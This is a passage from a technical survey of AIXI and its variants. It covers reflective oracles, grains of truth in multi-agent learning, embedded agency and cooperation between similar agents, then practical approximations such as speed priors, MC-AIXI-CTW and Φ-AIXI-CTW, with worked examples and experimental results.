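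The training method may partly explain why the ReLU networks collapsed. The networks had at most four layers, but the method had to trace the effect of each adjustment through ten simulated actions, so they were effectively up to 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that instability in these calculations could explain some of the difference.

They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises reward. The experiments involved no reward, so they did not test this. Even if the speculation is correct, a designer may not want high interactivity. For example, a mail sorter whose letters always follow the same pattern may do best with a fixed program, which scores zero on the practical measure.

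## Changing AIXI for worlds that contain the agent and others like it

In Orseau and Ring's framework, a designer outside the world supplies the probability distribution used to rank programs. A learning agent, however, needs its own beliefs about the world it is part of. AIXI cannot form accurate beliefs about a world that contains it, because its prior gives weight only to environments that some program can generate, and no program computes AIXI's policy.

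Suppose AIXI repeatedly plays rock-paper-scissors against a second AIXI. For the first player, the opponent is part of the environment, and the opponent's moves are percepts. A program that generated those percepts would have to compute an AIXI's response to any sequence of moves. In general no such program exists, so the true environment has zero weight in the first player's prior. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses such an opponent to show that AIXI fails to capture an essential property of real agents, namely that they cannot be more powerful than the world they live in.

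AIXI might still predict such an opponent fairly well. If a 30-bit program forecasts the opponent's moves with some success, AIXI's total prediction error is at most about 30 bits greater than that program's. But there is no comparable guarantee for AIXI's actions when its prior doesn't include the true environment.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists already knew of a version of this problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, learn about each other by Bayes' rule and always choose the best reply to their current beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

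A class of policies meets the condition only if it contains the best replies of players whose beliefs cover that same class. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class with this property.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a small example from the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. For each $t$, the policy $g_t$ cooperates until cycle $t$ or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. A patient player who is sure of facing $g_{10}$ should cooperate through cycle 8 and defect from cycle 9, one cycle before the opponent would. This policy is $g_9$, which belongs to the same class. A player who is unsure of $t$ also ends up with a policy of this form.

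Adding the policy tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last action, breaks the property. If the opponent might be playing tit for tat, an agent can do better by returning to cooperation after a round of defection, but none of the policies $g_t$ ever does so.

The class of all computable policies fails because the best reply to a mixture of them is generally incomputable and therefore outside the class. The class of all policies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every policy a positive weight.

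### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat this mismatch in computing power as one part of a wider problem, which they illustrate by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, is made of the same parts and has no fixed channels for input and output. Demski and Garrabrant consider AIXI a good theory of Alexei and want a comparable theory of Emmy.

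They sort the open questions into four groups:

- **Decision theory** asks how an agent can compare its possible actions when its choice is itself a fact about the world.
- **Embedded world-models** concerns how an agent can model a world that is too large to fit inside it.
- **Robust delegation** covers the design of trustworthy successors, including the obstacle from Löb's theorem described earlier.
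- **Subsystem alignment** is the task of keeping an agent's own parts from pursuing conflicting goals.

The five-and-ten problem shows how self-knowledge can lead to a bad decision. An agent that knows its own source code chooses between \$5 and \$10. It searches for proofs of what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that \$5 yields more, it takes \$5. Otherwise it takes \$10.

With enough time, the agent takes the \$5 because it finds a proof of the statement "if the agent takes \$5 it gets 5, and if it takes \$10 it gets 0". Finding such a proof would lead the agent to take the \$5, which would make the statement true. The first half would be true because the agent would get 5, and the second because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent's formal system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement.

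An agent that uses probabilities has a related difficulty. If it is certain that it will not take the \$10, it has to divide by zero to calculate its expected reward given that it takes the \$10.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI's prior covers only percepts and takes the actions as given. Cole Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct change to this arrangement in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats the whole history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ as the output of one unknown process. It uses Solomonoff's prior $\xi_U$ for sequences and predicts each percept by

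$$\xi_U(e_k \mid h a_k) = \frac{\xi_U(h a_k e_k)}{\xi_U(h a_k)}$$

where $h$ is the history before cycle $k$. A hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

This changes how the agent chooses. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, X and Y, equally likely. Under X, the agent takes action L with probability 0.9, and every action brings a reward of 1. Under Y, the agent takes L with probability 0.1, and every action brings a reward of 0. AIXI values both L and R at 0.5, since neither hypothesis lets the action affect the reward. Joint AIXI values L at 0.9 and R at 0.1, because taking L is evidence for X and taking R is evidence for Y.

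Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. It recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory counts only an action's effects.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint prediction can fail in a trivial environment where each percept copies the action the agent has just taken. For some action sequences, the predicted probability of the correct percept does not converge to 1. The probability assigned to the whole percept sequence falls to 0, whereas under AIXI's own mixture it stays above a fixed positive number. Any action sequence that causes this failure must be incomputable.

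The failure depends on a feature of Solomonoff's prior. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Dividing each probability by their sum makes them add up to 1. If the prior assigns 0.3 to one symbol and 0.2 to the other, the rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.4. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this rescaling, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. In the copying environment, the wrong symbol's probability therefore becomes negligible relative to the right one's, so the missing probability must belong to the hypothesis that the history ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this convergence result extends to environments with chance events.

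Their negative result also assumes that an adversary selects the actions. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce the harmful sequence, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent performs badly when it chooses its own actions. They had to assume an adversary because the agent's actions come from a policy outside its set of hypotheses. Joint prediction doesn't limit computation, and the agent remains more powerful than any world it considers.

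### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, since the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. An oracle for the halting problem does not help, because a machine with that oracle can predict ordinary programs but not other machines that use the same oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found an oracle that can answer questions about machines that use it. A query consists of a program $M$, which may flip coins and call the oracle, and a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. For a program that outputs either 0 or 1, the oracle must obey two rules:

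$$\Pr(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1$$

$$\Pr(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0$$

If the probability equals $p$ exactly, the oracle may answer at random.

The obvious problem for such an oracle is a program that queries it about the program's own output and then does the opposite. Let $M$ query the oracle about itself with a threshold of 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

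1. If $q$ is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The second rule then requires the oracle always to answer 0, which would make $q = 0$.
2. If $q$ is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The first rule then requires the oracle always to answer 1, which would make $q = 1$.
3. If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Neither rule applies, so the oracle is free to answer at random, and $q = 1/2$ is allowed.

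So one half is the only consistent answer. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives $q = 0.3$, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

An oracle has to satisfy the rules for all programs at once, including programs that query each other in long loops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent with two actions can choose between them with a single query. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

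$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If $u_0 = 1$ and $u_1 = 0.75$, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. If the two utilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal.

The program $E$ can simulate a world that contains other agents of the same kind, because each agent queries the oracle instead of simulating the others to the end. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins otherwise. If the first player chose heads with probability 0.6, tails would be strictly better for the second, so the oracle would have to make the second player always choose tails. The first player's best choice would then also be to always choose tails, which contradicts the 0.6. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players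 choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that, in games played once, agents that choose this way and share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. Their agents treat opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, with no separate list of players.

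The theorem relies heavily on the agents sharing one oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each can pass on the left or right. One reflective oracle makes both choose left, and another makes both choose right. A driver using the first oracle could crash into a driver using the second, even though each chose the best response to their own oracle's prediction.

### AIXI with a reflective oracle

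Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor replaced the ordinary programs in AIXI's prior with programs that can call a reflective oracle. Their version of AIXI can reason about environments that contain other reasoners as powerful as itself.

Leike and colleagues supplied several of the missing proofs. Some programs in the prior never produce a percept. The oracle assigns the leftover probability to the possible outputs, so every program defines a complete environment. The mixture of all these environments is then also in the class. A machine with the oracle can also run the best policy for any environment in the class. A Bayesian agent whose prior covers the class can therefore be part of an environment in the class, and every such agent has a grain of truth about the others.

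Raising the power of the worlds in this way need not make the agent harder to compute than AIXI. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds up a table of answers:

1. At stage $k$, the table contains answers to the first $k$ queries, each rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
2. The algorithm runs the programs in these queries for $k$ steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and checks whether any answer already breaks a rule.
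3. If the table passes, the algorithm looks for a more precise table with one more query. If no extension passes, it goes back a stage and tries a different table.

Each stage has finitely many tables, so the algorithm revises each answer only finitely many times. At stage 10, the search covers about $10^{30}$ possible tables.

An exactly optimal policy with this oracle is also limit-computable. For AIXI with an infinite horizon, Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable policy only by accepting a small loss of value, partly because of ties between actions. A reflective oracle can break these ties at random.

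Such an oracle cannot solve the halting problem, even though it answers questions about what programs do. Let $M$ run some program and output 1 when that program halts. If the program halts, the oracle must report that $M$ outputs 1. If the program never halts, $M$ outputs nothing, but the oracle may still report that it outputs 1.

### What the agents learn to play

A grain of truth is not enough for good play when the agents do not know which game they are in. In a Matching Pennies example from Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always playing heads. Both players' priors give positive weight to the true environment, but each player has a dogmatic prior for its own routine, so neither tries anything else.

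Thompson sampling avoids the problem because it makes each agent test its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use it, the probability that an agent's policy is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of its best reply approaches 1. The agents don't need to know the game or even that other players exist. Their replies may still be poor in situations that never arise, because they have no experience of those situations.

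Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They found that the 2016 paper had neither fully formulated nor proved a solution for it. That paper lacked a policy, inside the class, that represents a player's uncertainty about an opponent. They constructed one using a program that queries the oracle about the program's own predictions. Bayesian players who use this policy as their prior come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, without Thompson sampling, if they know the game, repeat it forever and observe each other's moves. The same method gives consistent beliefs to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

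Their result appears to conflict with two earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar had shown that no class of policies can combine learnable opponents, near-best replies, closure under simple changes and a condition called purity. Purity requires that for every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that always picks an action to which the randomising policy gives at least some fixed probability. The oracle class violates purity. In cycle $t$, one of its policies checks what the $t$-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite, so every deterministic program on the list disagrees with it at some point.

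Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that adding small random amounts to the rewards means two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and in Matching Pennies they cannot both predict each other and play their best replies. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their model does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards, and that the oracle is flexible enough to make two values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction, but convergence to random play then depends heavily on exact ties arranged by the oracle.

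They also acknowledge that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, but suggest that this assumption might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or components of a single mind.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents can converge to a Nash equilibrium and still do badly. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike points out that two Thompson samplers may defect forever in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, because constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium. In a single round, the oracle-based agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect even against exact copies of themselves, because they use causal decision theory, which holds the copy's action fixed while comparing the agent's own possible actions.

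Alexander Meulemans and colleagues developed a different kind of agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent's policy and everything around it. Like joint AIXI, the agent predicts its actions as well as its percepts, so it can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability $s$, the expected payoffs are

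$$\text{cooperate: } 3s \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } s + 5(1-s) = 5 - 4s$$

Cooperation is better when $s$ exceeds $5/7$, or about 0.71. At $s = 0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. A causal agent instead assumes that the opponent cooperates with a probability $c$ that does not depend on the agent's choice. It values cooperation at $3c$ and defection at $1 + 4c$, so it always defects.

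Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to believe that other agents are similar to it. If two agents run unrelated 1,000-bit programs, describing their universe takes about 2,000 bits. If they run the same program, the description might take only 1,020 bits, with the extra 20 saying that the program runs twice. Before any evidence, the universe with the shared program has $2^{980}$ times the weight of any particular universe with unrelated programs. There are many more universes with unrelated programs, which offsets much of this advantage, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. That information may not be enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

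They define two equilibrium concepts for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best reply according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is the best reply given the agents' true similarities. If the agents have a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium.

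That guarantee is limited because it doesn't rule out false beliefs about actions an agent never takes. An agent that always cooperates sees whether others cooperate too, but it never sees what they would have done had it defected. It may cooperate only because it falsely believes that they would have defected too. Two agents that always defect may be equally wrong about what would happen if one of them cooperated. The five-and-ten problem is similar because a mistaken belief about an action keeps the agent from trying it and discovering the mistake.

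Whether cooperating with a copy is rational remains disputed. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent cannot influence its copy, and that defection yields a higher payoff whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of the world should take its real similarity to other agents into account, and that copies who do so each receive 3 instead of 1. However, a wrong estimate of similarity can lower the agent's payoff. An agent that assumed $s = 0.9$ would cooperate with an unrelated opponent that always defects, and would receive 0 until it corrected its estimate.

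### Equal power without a deadline

Like reflective AIXI, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues uses reflective oracles so that its hypotheses can include other universal agents. Both approaches put the agent and the world at the same level of incomputability, and neither limits how much computation the agent may use.

An agent with a reflective oracle still knows every consequence of its beliefs, as AIXI does, which Demski and Garrabrant consider a major remaining weakness. A real agent may know the rules of chess and the position on the board without knowing who wins with best play. They see more promise for handling that kind of ignorance in theories of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, where the agent assigns probabilities to statements it has not had time to check.

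Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, but they call the missing limit its main fault, and a serious one. They also say it is unclear how the agent would treat its own repeated self-improvement.

People and machines with limited resources cannot follow an endless chain of mutual prediction, and Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a reflective oracle is one possible model of how the chain ends. Bounded optimality does not need such a model when one program faces a fixed set of environments, because the designer evaluates the program from outside and the program does not have to represent itself. The circularity returns if two designers each look for the best reply to the other's program. Both players have a definite limit in Neyman's work on finite automata, described earlier, but his result covers particular repeated games whose rules the players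 already know.

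## Approximating AIXI with restricted models and sampled plans

A reflective oracle makes the world as powerful as AIXI, but no computer can supply one. Two parts of AIXI's equation make it unusable in practice: the mixture over all environment programs, which it uses to learn, and the expectimax search, which it uses to plan. To build agents that run, researchers have replaced the first with a smaller mixture that a computer can update and the second with a method that skips most possible futures. Unlike AIXItl, which searches for complete agents, this approach lets a designer change each part separately.

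### Speed priors

One way to make the mixture computable is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a distribution, the speed prior, in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compared it with a variant of their own. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

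and the variant is

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Both sums run over the programs that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the time $p$ takes to print $x$. Under $S_{Kt}$, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length, as in Levin's $Kt$. The weights below are for two programs that print the same string.

| Prior | 20 bits, $2^{20}$ steps | 30 bits, $2^5$ steps |
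|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-30}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-35}$ |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-60}$ | $2^{-65}$ |

Solomonoff's prior favours the short program by a factor of 1,024, while $S_{Kt}$ favours the fast one by a factor of 32. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ still favours the short program because it counts length twice. But as the string grows, programs slower by more than a constant factor lose their influence under both speed priors.

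Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ does well on any source whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. If the source is deterministic, the number of errors in the first $n$ predictions grows only as $\log n$. If it involves chance, the predictor's expected loss is at most about $\sqrt{n \log n}$ higher than that of a predictor that knows the source. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, they could prove only the deterministic result.

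These predictors are computable but very slow. The known methods take exponential time for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$, and Filan and colleagues show that neither can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, a polynomial-time program could run the predictor and always print the bit it gave the lower probability. The predictor should make few errors on this sequence, because the sequence is computable in polynomial time, but it would be wrong about every bit. A predictor that succeeds on all sequences of a given difficulty must therefore be harder to compute than any of them.

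On sequences that are easy to compute, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. For a sequence that takes $n^2$ steps to compute, the proven bound on its running time grows as $n^6 \log n$, with a constant that quadruples for each bit of the generating program. For a thousand predictions and a 20-bit program, the bound is at least $10^{30}$ steps.

Speed priors keep a version of Solomonoff's prediction guarantee, but only for sources that are easy to compute. Filan and colleagues' results don't cover agents whose actions influence the sequence, and a planner would still have to search the possible futures.

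### A mixture of suffix trees

The first approximation that ran on ordinary tasks used a much narrower set of models. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009; final journal version 2011) built an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. They regarded AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that could guide algorithm design, and wanted to show that it could lead to a practical algorithm.

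The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones, using prediction suffix trees as its models. It starts at a tree's root and follows one branch for the last bit, another for the bit before it, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. Leaves can be at different depths, so a tree might use only one bit of context after a 1 but two after a 0.

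Each leaf estimates its probability by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed its context, the probability of a 1 is

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

An agent doesn't know in advance which tree is right, so it should average over all of them. There are 5 possible trees of depth at most 2 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, and the number roughly squares with each further level. Context tree weighting, a data-compression method that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes this average without listing the trees. It stores a single full tree, with counts at every node, and calculates a weighted probability for each node $n$:

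$$P_w^n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{count}}^n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

Here $P_{\text{count}}^n$ is the probability that the counting rule assigns to all the bits seen at node $n$, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the node's two children. The first term covers trees that stop at this node, and the second covers trees that continue past it. At the maximum depth $D$, only the counting term remains. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf, so the number of steps per bit is proportional to $D$. Updating each tree separately would take about $2^{2^D}$ steps.

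### Two levels by hand

Veness and colleagues illustrate the tree with the history 1001 and a depth of 2. The first two bits serve only as context. The third bit is 0, and the two bits before it, latest first, are 0 and 1. The fourth bit is 1, and the two bits before it are 0 and 0.

Each of the leaves 01 and 00 has now seen one bit, which has probability 1/2 under the counting rule. The node above them, for contexts that end in 0, has seen a 0 and then a 1. The rule gives the 0 a probability of 1/2 and the 1 a probability of 1/4, so their joint probability is 1/8. The weighted probability at this node is

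$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

The node for contexts that end in 1 has seen nothing, so its weighted probability is 1. The root has seen the same two bits as the node for 0, and its weighted probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{5}{32}$$

This equals the average over all five trees, with a weight of 1/2 for the tree that ignores context and 1/8 for each of the others. After the third bit alone, the root's value was 1/2, so the agent had assigned a probability of $(5/32)/(1/2) = 5/16$ to the fourth bit being 1. The combined weight of the two trees that distinguish 00 from 01 has risen from 25% to 40%, because in those trees a 0 after one context does not make a 0 more likely after the other.

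AIXI's universal prior gives an environment $\rho$ the weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\rho$. The prior on trees similarly gives a tree $M$ the weight $2^{-\Gamma(M)}$, where $\Gamma(M)$ is the length of a code for the tree's shape.

The agent predicts percepts from a context that includes its actions, but it never predicts the actions themselves. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) uses a single context tree to predict all the bits. The final version uses a separate tree for each bit of a percept, so it does not treat a reward bit as an observation bit. It performed at least as well as the single tree, and slightly better on some tasks.

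### Sampling the future

For planning, Veness and colleagues adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which was already successful in computer Go. Their version, called ρUCT, simulates possible futures with the mixture of trees and keeps an average of the total reward that followed each action. One simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the present, choose actions within the part of the search tree already built, and draw each percept at random from the model.
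2. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Choose random actions from there until the horizon of $m$ cycles.
4. Update the averages for every history along the way.

In the first step, the algorithm has to divide its simulations between actions that look good and actions it has rarely tried. It picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

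where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward so far, rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $T$ counts visits, and $C$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, $m = 10$ and $C = 1$. An action that averaged 6 over 90 simulations scores $0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83$, while one that averaged 5 over 10 simulations scores $0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18$. The next simulation therefore tries the second action, although its average is lower.

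During a simulation, the agent updates the counts in its context trees as if each imagined percept were real. Later predictions in the same simulation then reflect what the agent would have learned by that point, as in AIXI's search. The agent reverses these updates afterwards.

Sampling plans takes much less computation than a full search. In a task with four actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 12 cycles, a full search covers $8^{12}$ histories, about 69 billion. Veness and colleagues' agent played this task nearly optimally with 500 simulations per action. As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to those of the full search.

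AIXI explores only when it expects to benefit from the information before its horizon ends. The approximate agent can look just a few cycles ahead, often too few to benefit from what it would learn. Veness and colleagues therefore added an exploration rule that is not part of AIXI, making the agent act at random with a probability that shrank over time.

### Results on small tasks

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks without telling it the rules. In two mazes and a grid, it had to find a goal with little or no information about its position. In Tiger, it could open one of two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger, or give up some reward to listen and get a report of the tiger's location that was right 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, it also had to stand up before opening a door, and listening helped only while it was sitting. The other tasks were noughts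 and crosses against a random player, rock-paper-scissors against a biased player, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards.

The table shows the resources for near-optimal play and the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles without random exploration. The last column is for a simpler planner that compares first actions by random simulation but builds no search tree.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward | Reward with simpler planner |
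|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
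| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For some tasks, the optimum is easy to check. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. This strategy is certain to win a quarter of all rounds and breaks even in the rest, for an average of 0.25. In noughts and crosses, a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than about 0.67 per move.

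Deep planning made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues attribute this to the modest tasks they chose, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore better evidence that the mixture of trees works than that the search does.

The experiments also included two rival learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree splits its history into states wherever a statistical test shows that the split helps predict reward. Active-LZ builds its contexts with a method from data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task where they could be compared. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not play noughts and crosses in a reasonable time because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree often did well, but its tests were so slow that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days of training.

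A harder test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent could see only walls, food and ghosts near it or in a direct line. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and its movements sometimes became erratic in long, empty corridors. Its limited memory may partly explain this. Each cycle took 26 bits to record, and the trees used only the last 96 bits, so the agent's predictions depended on fewer than four cycles.

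### Which guarantees carry over

AIXI's prediction guarantee covers every computable environment, while MC-AIXI-CTW's covers stationary $n$-Markov environments. In these, the next percept depends only on the latest action and the last $n$ cycles, and the rule relating them never changes. If the trees are deep enough to cover those cycles, the total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles, and the agent's estimate of any fixed policy's value converges to the true value.

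AIXI's average reward approaches the optimum if its prior covers only environments in which an agent can always recover from mistakes. Veness and colleagues argue that the same holds for their mixture in $n$-Markov environments of this type, but they say the argument isn't completely rigorous. The argument also requires a horizon that grows with the agent's lifetime and an unlimited number of simulations. The agent in their experiments looked ahead between 2 and 12 cycles, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

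There is also no proof that the agent is bounded-optimal. Veness and colleagues chose the tree depth and horizon for each task by hand to balance capability against computation time. A different division of the same computation time, or a different type of program, might have performed better.

The agent fails when short trees predict the environment poorly. A tree has to learn separate counts for every context it distinguishes, even if many of those contexts mean the same thing. This may be why the agent needed five million rounds of a three-card game. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

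Between 2012 and 2014, Veness, Marc Bellemare and others extended the mixture to larger classes of models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) still described it as an open problem whether a good practical approximation of AIXI could be built.

### Trees of logical features

Veness and colleagues had suggested that each level of a tree could branch on a yes-or-no question about the whole history, instead of on one recent bit. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng developed this idea into an agent called Φ-AIXI-CTW. Its questions are predicates, functions that return true or false for any history, and a designer can use a formal logic to build complicated ones from simple parts.

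In one of the test games, a bet usually wins if the number of cycles so far is a multiple of certain numbers and usually loses otherwise. The observations are always the same. A suffix tree cannot count the cycles directly, but a predicate such as "the number of cycles is a multiple of 7" gives the agent the relevant information in one bit.

The answers to the chosen predicates form the agent's state. With 20 predicates there are $2^{20}$ possible states, about a million, however long the history. The agent uses context tree weighting to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, and plans with ρUCT. For $D$ predicates, it averages over about $2^{2^D}$ models, with computation per bit proportional to $D$.

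The method is still too slow if the designer supplies thousands of predicates, so the agent has to select some first. For each reward, it looks for predicates that help to identify states in which that reward is unusually likely. It combines these predicates into a rule that returns yes or no for every combination of their values, then removes any predicate that never changes the result. For example, if the rule is "yes when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both true", the agent removes $x_2$.

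The order in which the procedure considers predicates can affect which ones survive. Yang-Zhao and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure on random subsets and keep the predicates that survive often enough.

### Controlling a simulated epidemic

Their main test was a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from an email network. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and recovered people eventually become susceptible again. A susceptible person with $k$ infectious neighbours becomes exposed in one step with probability

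$$\frac{1 - (1-\beta)^k}{\omega}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\omega$ is the person's immunity level. With $\beta = 0.1$ and three infectious neighbours, the probability is about 27% without vaccination and 2.7% at an immunity level of 10.

Each person has one of four disease states and one of three immunity levels, so the population has $12^{1133}$ possible states, or about $10^{1223}$, before counting quarantines. The agent sees only test results, and many people are untested. In each step, it can do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine a chosen share of the best-connected people. Quarantine reduces the reward by 1 per person, and vaccination reduces it by 0.5. Positive tests also reduce the reward, and ending the epidemic adds 2 per person.

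Yang-Zhao and colleagues gave the agent 1,489 predicates, about such things as the observed infection rate and the share of recent actions of each type, and its selection method kept 23 to 34 of them. When infections were costly and vaccines weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. With stronger vaccines, it vaccinated in most steps and quarantined occasionally. U-Tree and another decision-tree method, PARSS-DT, did not improve with training. Neither did Φ-AIXI-CTW when random forests, a standard selection method, chose the predicates instead.

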